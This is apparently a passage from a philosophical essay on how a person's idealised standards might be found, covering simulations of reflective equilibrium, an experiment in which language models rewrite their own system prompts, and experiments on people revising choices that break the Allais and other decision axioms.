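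Suppose Miriam keeps the Sabbath because she believes that God commands it. Over the years she has also come to love the quiet and the family meals. An idealiser who is convinced that there is no God replaces her belief. She then has no reason to keep the Sabbath if her goal was to obey God, but she still has one if her goal was to live as her family has always lived. She may never have separated these goals, and her behaviour so far may not show which one she had.

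One reply in that discussion was that most people's beliefs and desires can be separated to some extent, and that for some people this is enough to show how to help them. Another reply was that the method used to extrapolate a person should supply the separation, since it may not exist in the person's mind. This second approach would give Miriam a definite answer, but a different method might give her a different one, and someone would have to choose between them.

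### Assumptions that would settle it

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

Machine learning researchers often assume that people's mistakes are random. In one version, the chance that a person picks an option is proportional to e^*v*, where *v* is its value to them. If Joe chooses cake over fruit nine days out of ten, cake must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than fruit. This assumption rules out weak will, because a weakness that recurs regularly isn't random. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate people's preferences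 along with them. They could then infer that Joe really wants fruit, but only because they decided how much weight is too much. Joe might agree with them, or he might think they undervalue spontaneity.

Bernheim instead assumes that only misunderstandings count as mistakes, and that people's judgements about what matters in itself should stand. Many people would accept this for their taste in fruit, but Harriet would not accept it for her malice, which she wants to be rid of even though it contains no factual error.

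An observer could also look inside the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, judging by his manner, that he has the winning hand. If her brain worked like a simple program, an observer could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the program stays in when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or when it is below.

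To do this, the observer has to know that some quantity in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning, which requires a theory of what brain states mean. That theory is the observer's and need not be among Alice's standards. It would also have to identify which of her goals are standards, since an unwilling addict's brain contains both his craving and his wish to be free of it.

The most natural solution is to ask people what they endorse. This assumes that they answer sincerely and that their answers should take priority over what they do. The second assumption raises the old question of why a higher-order desire should prevail. Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the order of the questions can affect how people describe their values. Answering a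 question is also behaviour, so an observer who doubts a person's rationality can doubt the answer too.

The rule "trust what I say on reflection" could be one of Joe's own standards, unlike a modeller's theory of error. An economist suggested to Infante and colleagues that Joe should choose the context that best represents his true self. They replied that his choice would probably depend on where he was when he made it. At the mirror he may say that hunger clouds his judgement, while in the cafeteria he may say that mirrors make people too hard on themselves.

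## Computer simulations of reasoners who revise their views

Someone who programs a simulated reasoner writes its standards herself, whereas Joe's friend has to guess his from what he does and says. The programmer can then run the reasoner from thousands of starting points and count how often it reaches each end point.

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) present a program that simulates reasoners revising their views. They were responding to critics who thought reflective equilibrium was too vague to assess, or even incoherent.

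### Omar's judgements

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. The reasoner has *commitments*, which are the sentences he accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles together with everything they imply. His commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can conflict in less obvious ways.

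Beisbart and colleagues' main example has seven sentences with no content. To make it easier to follow, suppose they are about promises. Two of them are general principles, "always keep promises" and "always do what helps people most". The other five are judgements about cases:

| Judgement | "Always keep promises" | "Always do what helps most" |
|---|---|---|
| *Grave*: tend your late aunt's grave, as you promised her | implies it | no verdict |
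| *Visit*: visit a friend as promised, though you could do more good at a food bank | implies it | rules it out |
| *Loan*: repay a friend who needs the money, as promised | implies it | implies it |
| *Stranger*: break a lunch promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital | rules it out | implies it |
| *Blood*: give blood | no verdict | implies it |

Omar starts with all five judgements and neither principle. The program scores his views by the formula

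Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F.

A is account, or how closely his theory matches his commitments. S is systematicity, which is higher when a few principles imply a lot. F is faithfulness to the commitments he started with. Each has a maximum of 1:

- A = 1 − (*a*/7)², where *a* counts 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies that he hasn't accepted.
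- S = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *q* is the number of sentences on which the theory gives a verdict, including the principles themselves.
- F = 1 − (*f*/7)², where *f* is the number of starting commitments he has dropped or denied.

The program first finds the theory that scores highest with Omar's current commitments. It then finds the commitments that score highest with that theory, and keeps alternating between these two steps. If options tie, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. It stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change.

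At step 1, two theories tie. One consists of "always do what helps most" and *Grave*, which serves as a second principle. The other consists of "always keep promises" and *Blood*. Suppose the program picks the first. This theory contradicts *Visit*. It also implies two things Omar hasn't accepted, namely the principle about helping and the falsity of the one about promises. So *a* = 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, and A = 0.9478. The theory has two principles and gives a verdict on all seven sentences, so S = 1 − (1/7)² = 0.9796. Omar hasn't given anything up yet, so F = 1. His score is 0.35 × 0.9478 + 0.55 × 0.9796 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9705. The rest of the run goes like this:

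| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts the theory "always do what helps most" plus *Grave* | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Accepts everything the theory implies, and so rejects *Visit* | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Drops *Grave* as a principle | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Drops *Grave* as a judgement | 0.9918 |
| 5 and 6 | No change | 0.9918 |

Step 3 leaves the theory with one fewer principle, which raises systematicity by 1/49. But the theory no longer covers the grave, so account falls by 1/49. The score rises only because systematicity has the larger weight.

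Omar ends up believing that he should always do what helps people most, and he has no opinion about his aunt's grave. If the program had picked the other theory at step 1, he would have ended up believing that he should always keep promises. He would then leave the stranger by the road and have no opinion about giving blood. Both end states have the highest possible score. His idealisation therefore has two possible results, as Ana's did, and which one he reaches depends on a random choice.

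### Stopping, and stopping in the best place

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run reaches a fixed point. The program changes the theory or the commitments only when doing so raises the score, and there are only finitely many combinations of the two, so the run must end. The model therefore can't represent someone like Tom, who went back and forth between gut feeling and lists.

The proof works because the weights stay the same. If Omar could change them along the way, a step that raised his score by the old weights might lower it by the new ones, and he could keep returning to the same positions.

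A run can also stop too soon, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Suppose account has a weight of 0.55 and systematicity 0.35. The trade at step 3 would then lower Omar's score, so he stops after step 2 with 0.9908. He could have reached 0.9918 by dropping *Grave* as a principle and as a judgement at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments with their usual weights, and 95% of the end points had the highest possible score. With their four example starting points and random weights, the figure was 88%.

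They point out that this raises a question writers on reflective equilibrium had mostly neglected, namely whether following the process justifies a person's views or is only a means of reaching the best state. The answer matters to Omar under the second set of weights. If his idealised self is the person the process produces, he should tend the grave, but if it is the version with the highest score, that self has no view about whether he should.

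### Do different people end up agreeing?

In 2023 the philosopher Andreas Freivogel used the model to test the old complaint that people disagree as much after reaching reflective equilibrium as they did at the start. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences, and gave each set two random collections of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He counted only "full" equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all of the reasoner's commitments and nothing else.

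About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, while the rest could lead to several because of ties. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 27% of those pairs they all led to the same one.

Two people can hold different views without contradicting each other, so Freivogel also checked whether their commitments were compatible. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But 17% of the pairs that began compatible became incompatible. In these cases, any theory that covered both people's views was unsystematic, so each person chose a more systematic theory, and the two theories conflicted.

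He then took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible collection of starting commitments, 2,186 for each set. These typically led to only about 22 different full equilibria. This large reduction answers critics who say that people can end up anywhere. Yet every sentence in all 30 sets was accepted in at least one full equilibrium and rejected in at least one other, so reflection did not settle any single question for everybody.

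Agreement also depended on the weights:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | One person has a single result | Two people reach the same result | Compatible at start | Compatible at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% |

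Freivogel thinks systematicity produces much of the agreement, because few theories are both simple and far-reaching. If so, the simulated reasoners agree partly because they all prefer such theories.

These rates may be too high or too low for real people. Both members of each pair had the same weights and accepted the same arguments, which is often not true of real people. On the other hand, they started from random views and never spoke to each other.

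A different model, in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), gave a gloomier result. Each simulated person was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a small number of them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter report that even people with the same starting point can reach different equilibria, depending on exactly how they bring principles and cases into line.

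### How much depends on the set-up

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants, each on 144,000 combinations of arguments, starting commitments and weights. They drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs, because the models' behaviour depended so heavily on these details.

The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that 76% of the original model's distinct end points had the highest possible score. But about half of the highest-scoring states were unreachable from the given starting point. *Full RE States* reports that only 9.3% of end points were full reflective equilibria (RE). Freivogel's 2023 results therefore describe a kind of success that is uncommon across the whole range of weights.

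A better search wouldn't make the result unique. In *General Ensemble Properties*, 62% of the combinations tested with the original scoring formula had more than one highest-scoring state, so ties like Omar's were typical.

The original program compares every possible theory at each step, which no person could do. One variant lets the reasoner change his mind about only one sentence at a time, and it ended at the highest possible score only 33% of the time. Real people also revise their views piecemeal, so they may be more likely than Omar to get stuck.

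Another variant removes the squares from the formula, and a tiny change in the weights can then reverse the result. Suppose Omar's theory contradicts one of his starting commitments. He loses one-seventh of the weight on account if he keeps the commitment, and one-seventh of the weight on faithfulness if he gives it up. He therefore gives up every such commitment if account has the larger weight, and none if faithfulness does. In the simulations reported in *Consistency*, reasoners who started with inconsistent commitments always became consistent when account had the larger weight and never did when faithfulness had it. Changing the weights on account and faithfulness from 0.31 and 0.30 to 0.30 and 0.31 would be enough to reverse the result.

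### Who sets the weights?

The weights act as Omar's metamoral criteria. They determine whether he should give up a principle or a judgement when the two conflict, which Ana's rules failed to do. But Omar didn't choose them, and he can't revise them in any of these versions of the model.

It is hard to see how the program should let a simulated reasoner choose his own weights. If he could choose whichever weights gave his current views the highest score, he could put all the weight on faithfulness at step 1, when he still holds all his starting commitments. He would then score a perfect 1 and never change his mind again. To rule this out, he would need standards for choosing weights, but those standards might conflict and need weights of their own.

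Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to set the weights. The method might require particular values, the right values might depend on the topic, or each person might choose their own. If people choose their own, the model can describe many ways of changing one's mind but provides little guidance about which to follow. If the method fixes the weights, philosophers could look for values that produce plausible results and match what defenders of reflective equilibrium expect. The philosophers, instead of Omar, would then be making adjustments to reach a reflective equilibrium, in this case about the method itself. Freivogel similarly chose his weights by searching for values that often led to full equilibria.

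A simulation can therefore establish that a given set of rules leads to one result, several or none. A single run like Omar's is enough to refute the claim that those rules always lead to a unique answer. But simulations cannot show, however many are run, that a real person gives systematicity a weight of 0.55 or would want to give it that weight.

### From seven sentences to language models

Omar's world is very small, and Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, object that formal models of reflective equilibrium use highly simplified sets of beliefs and usually leave out learning. They work instead with language models, which can sometimes become more accurate without outside correction. Qiu and colleagues argue that several methods for achieving this are, exactly or approximately, searches for the set of answers that best fit together.

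They prove that one such search tends towards highly coherent sets of answers. But their proof assumes that the order in which a model processes examples makes no difference, which they accept may be only roughly true when it processes them one after another. Their explanation of why coherence improves accuracy also assumes that the original model is already a good guide to the truth, much like Yudkowsky's condition that a mind has to start out well enough. And the explanation concerns questions with correct answers, which may not include Harriet's questions about what to value.

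Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let language models revise their own standards more directly. He gave six models released in 2024 and 2025 an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Each model could draft a new prompt, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and adopt it or try again. It could also declare that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

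Stroganov tried three instructions. One set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to make itself better by any definition it chose. He ran each model three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

Stroganov also checked some of the changes that models had made when asked to improve. Each model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which answer. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

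| Model | Finished, no goal | Finished, "happier" | Finished, "better" | New answer better | Old answer better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
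| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The blind test measures each new prompt by the standards of the old one, as renormalising requires. By that test, none of the sampled changes improved GPT-4o's prompt, but the model kept making changes. Stroganov let one run continue for 101 rounds, and it still hadn't finished. About 30% of the distinct words in its prompt were new each round, and the improvements it described were mostly new adjectives. GPT-5.1 did worse, often adopting a longer prompt whose answers it rated lower when it wasn't told which prompt had produced them.

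The two Claude models always finished, usually within three rounds. They tested each version more thoroughly than the other models did and rejected about 70% of their drafts. They still may not have found the best prompt by their own standards, since a model may stop either because no improvement is possible or because it hasn't noticed one. Most of their gains came from the first change. Of the six later changes they made when asked to improve, two were better, two were worse and two made no clear difference.

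The instruction also affected whether runs finished. Models finished 15 of 18 runs when given no goal, but only 7 of 18 when asked to improve. Grok-4 finished every run with the first two instructions. When asked to improve, it kept adding worthy causes, such as "health literacy", to its list of values until it reached a technical limit after 18 or 19 rounds. There is always another good cause to add, so a reasoner who counts every addition as an improvement has no fixed point.

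The values expressed in the prompts changed less than the wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, even after a hundred revisions. Each model's prompts also had a typical length and vocabulary across runs. But runs of the same model produced different results, even with the same instruction. When asked to make itself happier, Grok-4 renamed itself "Lumen" in one run and remained Grok in the other two. These findings cover only the text of the prompts, which a model may not act on.

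The companies that built these models had already trained them to behave as assistants, so even a model with an empty prompt started with some values. This training may explain why the same values kept returning, and it also shapes what each model counts as an improvement. The models could rewrite their prompts any number of times, but they couldn't change their training, just as Omar couldn't change his weights.

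## Experiments on people who meet their own inconsistencies

Omar's weights determined whether he gave up a principle or a judgement when the two conflicted. Real people have to decide this for themselves, and since the 1960s researchers have studied how they do it. In a typical experiment, the researchers lead people into choices that break some rule of rational choice, point out the conflict and let them choose again.

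### The Allais problem

Much of this research concerns a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais put to Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952. In the version with the usual sums, people face two choices. In one, they choose between

- A: $1 million for certain;
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the other, they choose between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing;
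- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this combination. It values an option by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let getting nothing have a utility of 0. For someone who prefers A to B,

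u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), and therefore 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).

For someone who prefers D to C, 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which is the opposite inequality. No utilities satisfy both, however cautious the person is.

Savage's device of numbered tickets makes it easier to see which axiom these choices break:

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
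| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

As in Savage's case, 89 tickets (12 to 100) have the same outcome under both options in each choice, and without them the two choices are identical. Under the independence axiom, whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them, so someone who picks A should also pick C. Savage's version of this axiom is called the sure-thing principle.

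Allais thought it reasonable to break the axiom. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone choosing between C and D will probably get nothing either way. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant this as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not a report of how people do choose. Savage, who had corrected himself, understood the conflict as well as Allais did and drew the opposite conclusion.

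The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a definition of irrationality that allows for both reactions. Behaviour is irrational for a person if she feels uneasy or embarrassed about it once someone explains the analysis to her. In *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, Gilboa describes this kind of rationality as robustness, because a decision is rational for a person if she still likes it after seeing the analysis. By this definition, choosing A and D was irrational for Savage but not for Allais.

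Gilboa's definition tests a choice by the person's own standards, so a rational choice is a kind of fixed point. But it tests the choice only against an explanation, and the result depends on how the explanation goes. Gilboa accepts that someone who keeps choosing A and D because he didn't follow the explanation still counts as rational. Someone else might feel embarrassed only because an expert seems to disapprove.

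### Arguing with people

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, reported one of the earliest of these experiments. He gave business executives choices in which they were likely to violate the axioms, discussed the conflicts with them and let them change their answers. According to Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, this early work suggested that people find transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C) compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But an executive talking with a decision expert may change an answer out of politeness, and the experimenter can't tell from a free discussion whether that happened.

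In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem. Anyone who broke the independence axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and anyone who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response. Defenders of the axiom had expected people to follow it once they understood it, and this result suggested otherwise. However, the sample was small and the money was hypothetical.

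The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. The results were:

| Before reading the argument | Obeyed the axiom afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people who broke the axiom hardly changed, going from 60 to 61, but 65 of the 147 switched between following it and breaking it. The arguments also changed how people broke it. At first, the violations were split about evenly between A and D, Allais's choices, and the reverse pattern of B and C, which nobody seems to have defended. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. So people did respond to reasons, since they mostly dropped the violation that had no argument behind it, and many took up the one that did.

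They also don't seem to have switched merely to please the experimenters. If they had, the two arguments should have worked equally well, but Savage's led 53% of its readers to obey the axiom, while Allais's led 36% to adopt his pattern. In a related experiment by Kruse, people who saw both arguments switched about as often as people who saw only the one against their own choices.

### Asking for the rule first

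An expert's argument still puts pressure on people, even when they hear one for each side. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided giving any arguments. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary retirement investments, and described the same investment in several ways. When a student's answers differed where they should have matched, the researchers pointed this out and let the student reconsider. They never stated the axiom behind the comparison.

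On average, the students' answers became more consistent with all the axioms except one related to regret, which was close to Allais's reason for choosing A. An early summary of the study, from a seminar at the University of Michigan, reported that the revised answers might also be less cautious. A pension adviser who relied on a client's first answers could therefore recommend the wrong investments if the revised answers are closer to what the client wants. Benjamin and colleagues assume that they are. But the students saw no rule they could reject, and pointing out that two answers differ may itself suggest that they should match.

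In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in three stages. In the first stage, participants saw general rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Suppose Priya accepts the rule that removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. If she picks lottery A from A, B and C, the rule will pick A for her when only A and B are on offer. The rules participants accepted could affect how much money they won, so they had a reason to accept only rules they liked.

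Participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to make them break rules they had accepted. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule and their choices, and could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither.

To measure pressure from the experimenter, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Someone who was only trying to be agreeable, or wanted to avoid the effort of choosing, would accept these too. About 85% of participants accepted each real rule on average, and only 11% accepted each reversed one. When they later saw conflicts, this is what they did:

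| Rule | Conflicts | Left them alone | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unwanted option changes nothing | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
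| Independence: mixing the same lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance: take the lottery that is more likely to beat any given prize | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other change. When people resolved a conflict in favour of either the rule or their choice, they sided with the real rules 79% of the time and with the reversed rules 36%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, as Savage thought his was.

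Of these experiments, this one comes closest to renormalising, because the participants chose the standard, saw that they had failed to meet it and decided whether to revise the standard or their choices. It also shows that standards and behaviour can be only loosely connected. People who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who preferred to choose for themselves broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

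Most people may accept a rule in the abstract but give it up when it conflicts with their own choices. Dominance was the most popular rule at the start, accepted by 90%, and also the one people most often gave up. They may have changed their minds about it, or not seen how it applied to the lotteries in front of them.

The results were less clear when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence axiom on 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its reverse at the same rate, so some of these changes may reflect a general willingness to follow whatever rule they are shown. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the axiom (36% versus 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often, so the more reflective participants were no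 more inclined to revise their choices to fit the axiom.

### Mistakes and deliberate exceptions

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time, accounting for multiple answers from the same person. For only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, they found clear evidence that people correct themselves towards the real rule more than towards its reverse. They then tested irrelevant alternatives on 451 new people online. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The effect replicated but was much smaller than in the original laboratory experiment.

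In this new sample, 78% of people accepted the rule and 51% accepted its reverse. So at least 29% accepted both rules, which give opposite instructions. It's hard to treat all of these answers as considered views about how to decide.

Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rules that people didn't correct towards. People may reject the independence axiom, or the axiom may be so complicated that they can't see when they have broken it. If they reject the axiom, idealising them should leave the violation alone, but if they don't understand it, idealising them should probably remove the violation. For some rules, there are also too few data to show much. For example, only seven conflicts involved the reverse of the consistency rule, compared with 52 involving the rule itself.

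Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, were concerned that absurd reversed rules make the real ones look better than they are. They left the reversed rules out. They also chose lotteries that a person might have a good reason to get "wrong", such as these:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
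| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and lottery 2 has 58%, so by the dominance rule everyone should take lottery 1. But in the last column lottery 1 pays nothing, and anyone who took it will know that lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who dreads regretting their choice may prefer lottery 2. In an earlier experiment, with prizes in pounds and a third of this size, 42% of 90 people preferred lottery 2.

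Herweg and colleagues let participants reconsider all their choices relevant to a rule together, whether or not they had accepted or broken the rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the rule in the end, and as intentional if the person kept it and did not endorse the rule in the end. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% made only mistakes and 52% intentionally broke at least one rule. Dominance was the only rule for which intentional violations didn't clearly outnumber mistakes.

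The disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is partly about lotteries, because people are more likely to defend a violation when they can see a reason for it, as they could with Allais's argument. It is also about what counts as an inconsistency. If Priya cares about regret, getting €0 when she could have had €30 is worse for her than just getting €0, and a table that lists only the money leaves this out. If the outcomes are described more fully, taking lottery 2 may break no rule. Someone therefore has to decide how to describe the outcomes before the experiment can show that she has contradicted herself.

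Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, defend the reasoning behind Savage's correction against one philosophical criticism, but deny that it supports the view that scientists can identify errors in other people's choices.

### Moral judgements and the order of cases

Lotteries are convenient because the rules are precise. Moral judgements are closer to what Ana and Harriet have to revise. The most relevant experiments on moral judgements study the order in which people consider things.

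Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of imaginary moral cases in different orders. Some of the cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, according to which causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups'. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

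Suppose a philosopher first considers pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, and judges it wrong. She then considers diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Because she has just condemned one killing, she may condemn this one too and see little need for a principle that distinguishes them. If she had started with the diverted trolley and approved of it, she might have wanted such a principle to explain why pushing the man is different. Either way, her principles would fit her judgements, as reflective equilibrium requires. The order of the cases can therefore affect which principle she accepts, and she may not realise it.

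Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that encouraging reflection didn't reduce the effects of order or wording on philosophers' moral judgments. They used trolley cases and a problem about a deadly disease, in which the same outcomes can be described as lives saved or as deaths. They made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. Philosophers were no less susceptible to the effects than other academics. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous article on later research, reports that the effects persist even among philosophers who say they are experts on these cases or already know them, and that further studies have confirmed the findings.

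This is direct evidence that order matters to real people, as Sobel thought it would for an adviser who lives many lives. But participants reflected only briefly, during a pause in a questionnaire. The differences were also between groups, so no participant learned that a different order would have changed her answers. Benjamin and colleagues' students did see their conflicting answers side by side, and many resolved the conflict. Philosophers might do the same, although they would still have to decide which answer to keep.

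Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people rely on their own moral views when they judge which answer reflects another person's true self. In their studies, observers were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour that the observers considered morally good. For example, if a man is attracted to other men and believes that homosexuality is a sin, an observer who shares his belief will tend to see the belief as his true self, while an observer who rejects it will tend to see the attraction that way.

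The same tendency could explain why removing Harriet's malice seems to reveal who she is, while removing her pity seems to damage her. This tendency is a reason not to let an observer pick out her true standards, however well the observer knows her. Harriet may be no more neutral when she judges herself, but at least the values influencing that judgement are hers.

### After the first correction

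All the experiments on lotteries examine very few steps of self-correction, usually only one. Nielsen and Rehbeck drew up each participant's list of conflicts before the final stage and didn't update it. Someone who had accepted both a rule and its reverse could break the reverse by changing her choices to fit the rule, but she would never see the new conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck leave it to later research whether people's revisions would converge over several rounds.

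People may also stop correcting themselves for reasons unrelated to approval, such as fatigue, which an observer could not distinguish from reaching a fixed point. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise a violation of a given rule and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left alone then rose from 33% to 65%, probably because they were tired.

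A stable group can be misleading in the same way. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 38% of those who obeyed the independence axiom stopped obeying it after reading an argument, and 53% of those who broke it started to obey it. Suppose they went through the procedure again and again, always reading the argument against their latest choices, and kept switching at these rates. The share who broke the axiom would settle at about

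0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.53) ≈ 42%,

which is almost exactly where it started. Yet about 44% of the group would change sides in every round, like Tom with his lists and gut feelings. In reality, most people would presumably make up their minds after hearing both arguments a few times. But a single round can't show whether they would, or whether the argument they heard first would have an advantage.

The participants could also only drop a rule or change a choice. They had no opportunity to question how they were resolving the conflict, or to replace the rule with a better one of their own. Ana had the same problem when she could only drop things. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, those who changed their choices to fit the axiom took 28 seconds on average before their first click, and those who gave up the axiom took 41. Harriet, by contrast, wants to know what she would think after a year.

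One way to study longer sequences is to ask many people about one step each and join the answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) as a way to decide which values an AI system should follow. They record people's values for particular situations on "values cards" and ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given situation. The answers form a "moral graph", in which each arrow points from one value to another that a participant considers wiser.

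Suppose a friend wants to leave a secure job to become a painter. One card is about protecting her from a mistake, another about respecting her decision, and a third about helping her find out what she is afraid of. If participants think respecting her decision is wiser than protecting her, and exploring her fears is wiser than either, every path of arrows ends at the third card. In the notation used earlier, each arrow is an application of R, and a card with no arrow leading away from it is a fixed point.

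This has an advantage over asking people to describe their ideal selves, because they can already compare two values by their own idea of wisdom. But the graph might have several cards with no arrows leading away, or its arrows might run in a circle, as the votes of the three Mayas did. Even a graph with a single end may not describe anyone's reflection. One participant may have judged that respecting the friend's decision is wiser than protecting her, and another that exploring her fears is wiser than respecting her decision. The path from protecting her to exploring her fears then combines two people's judgments, and perhaps neither person would accept both.
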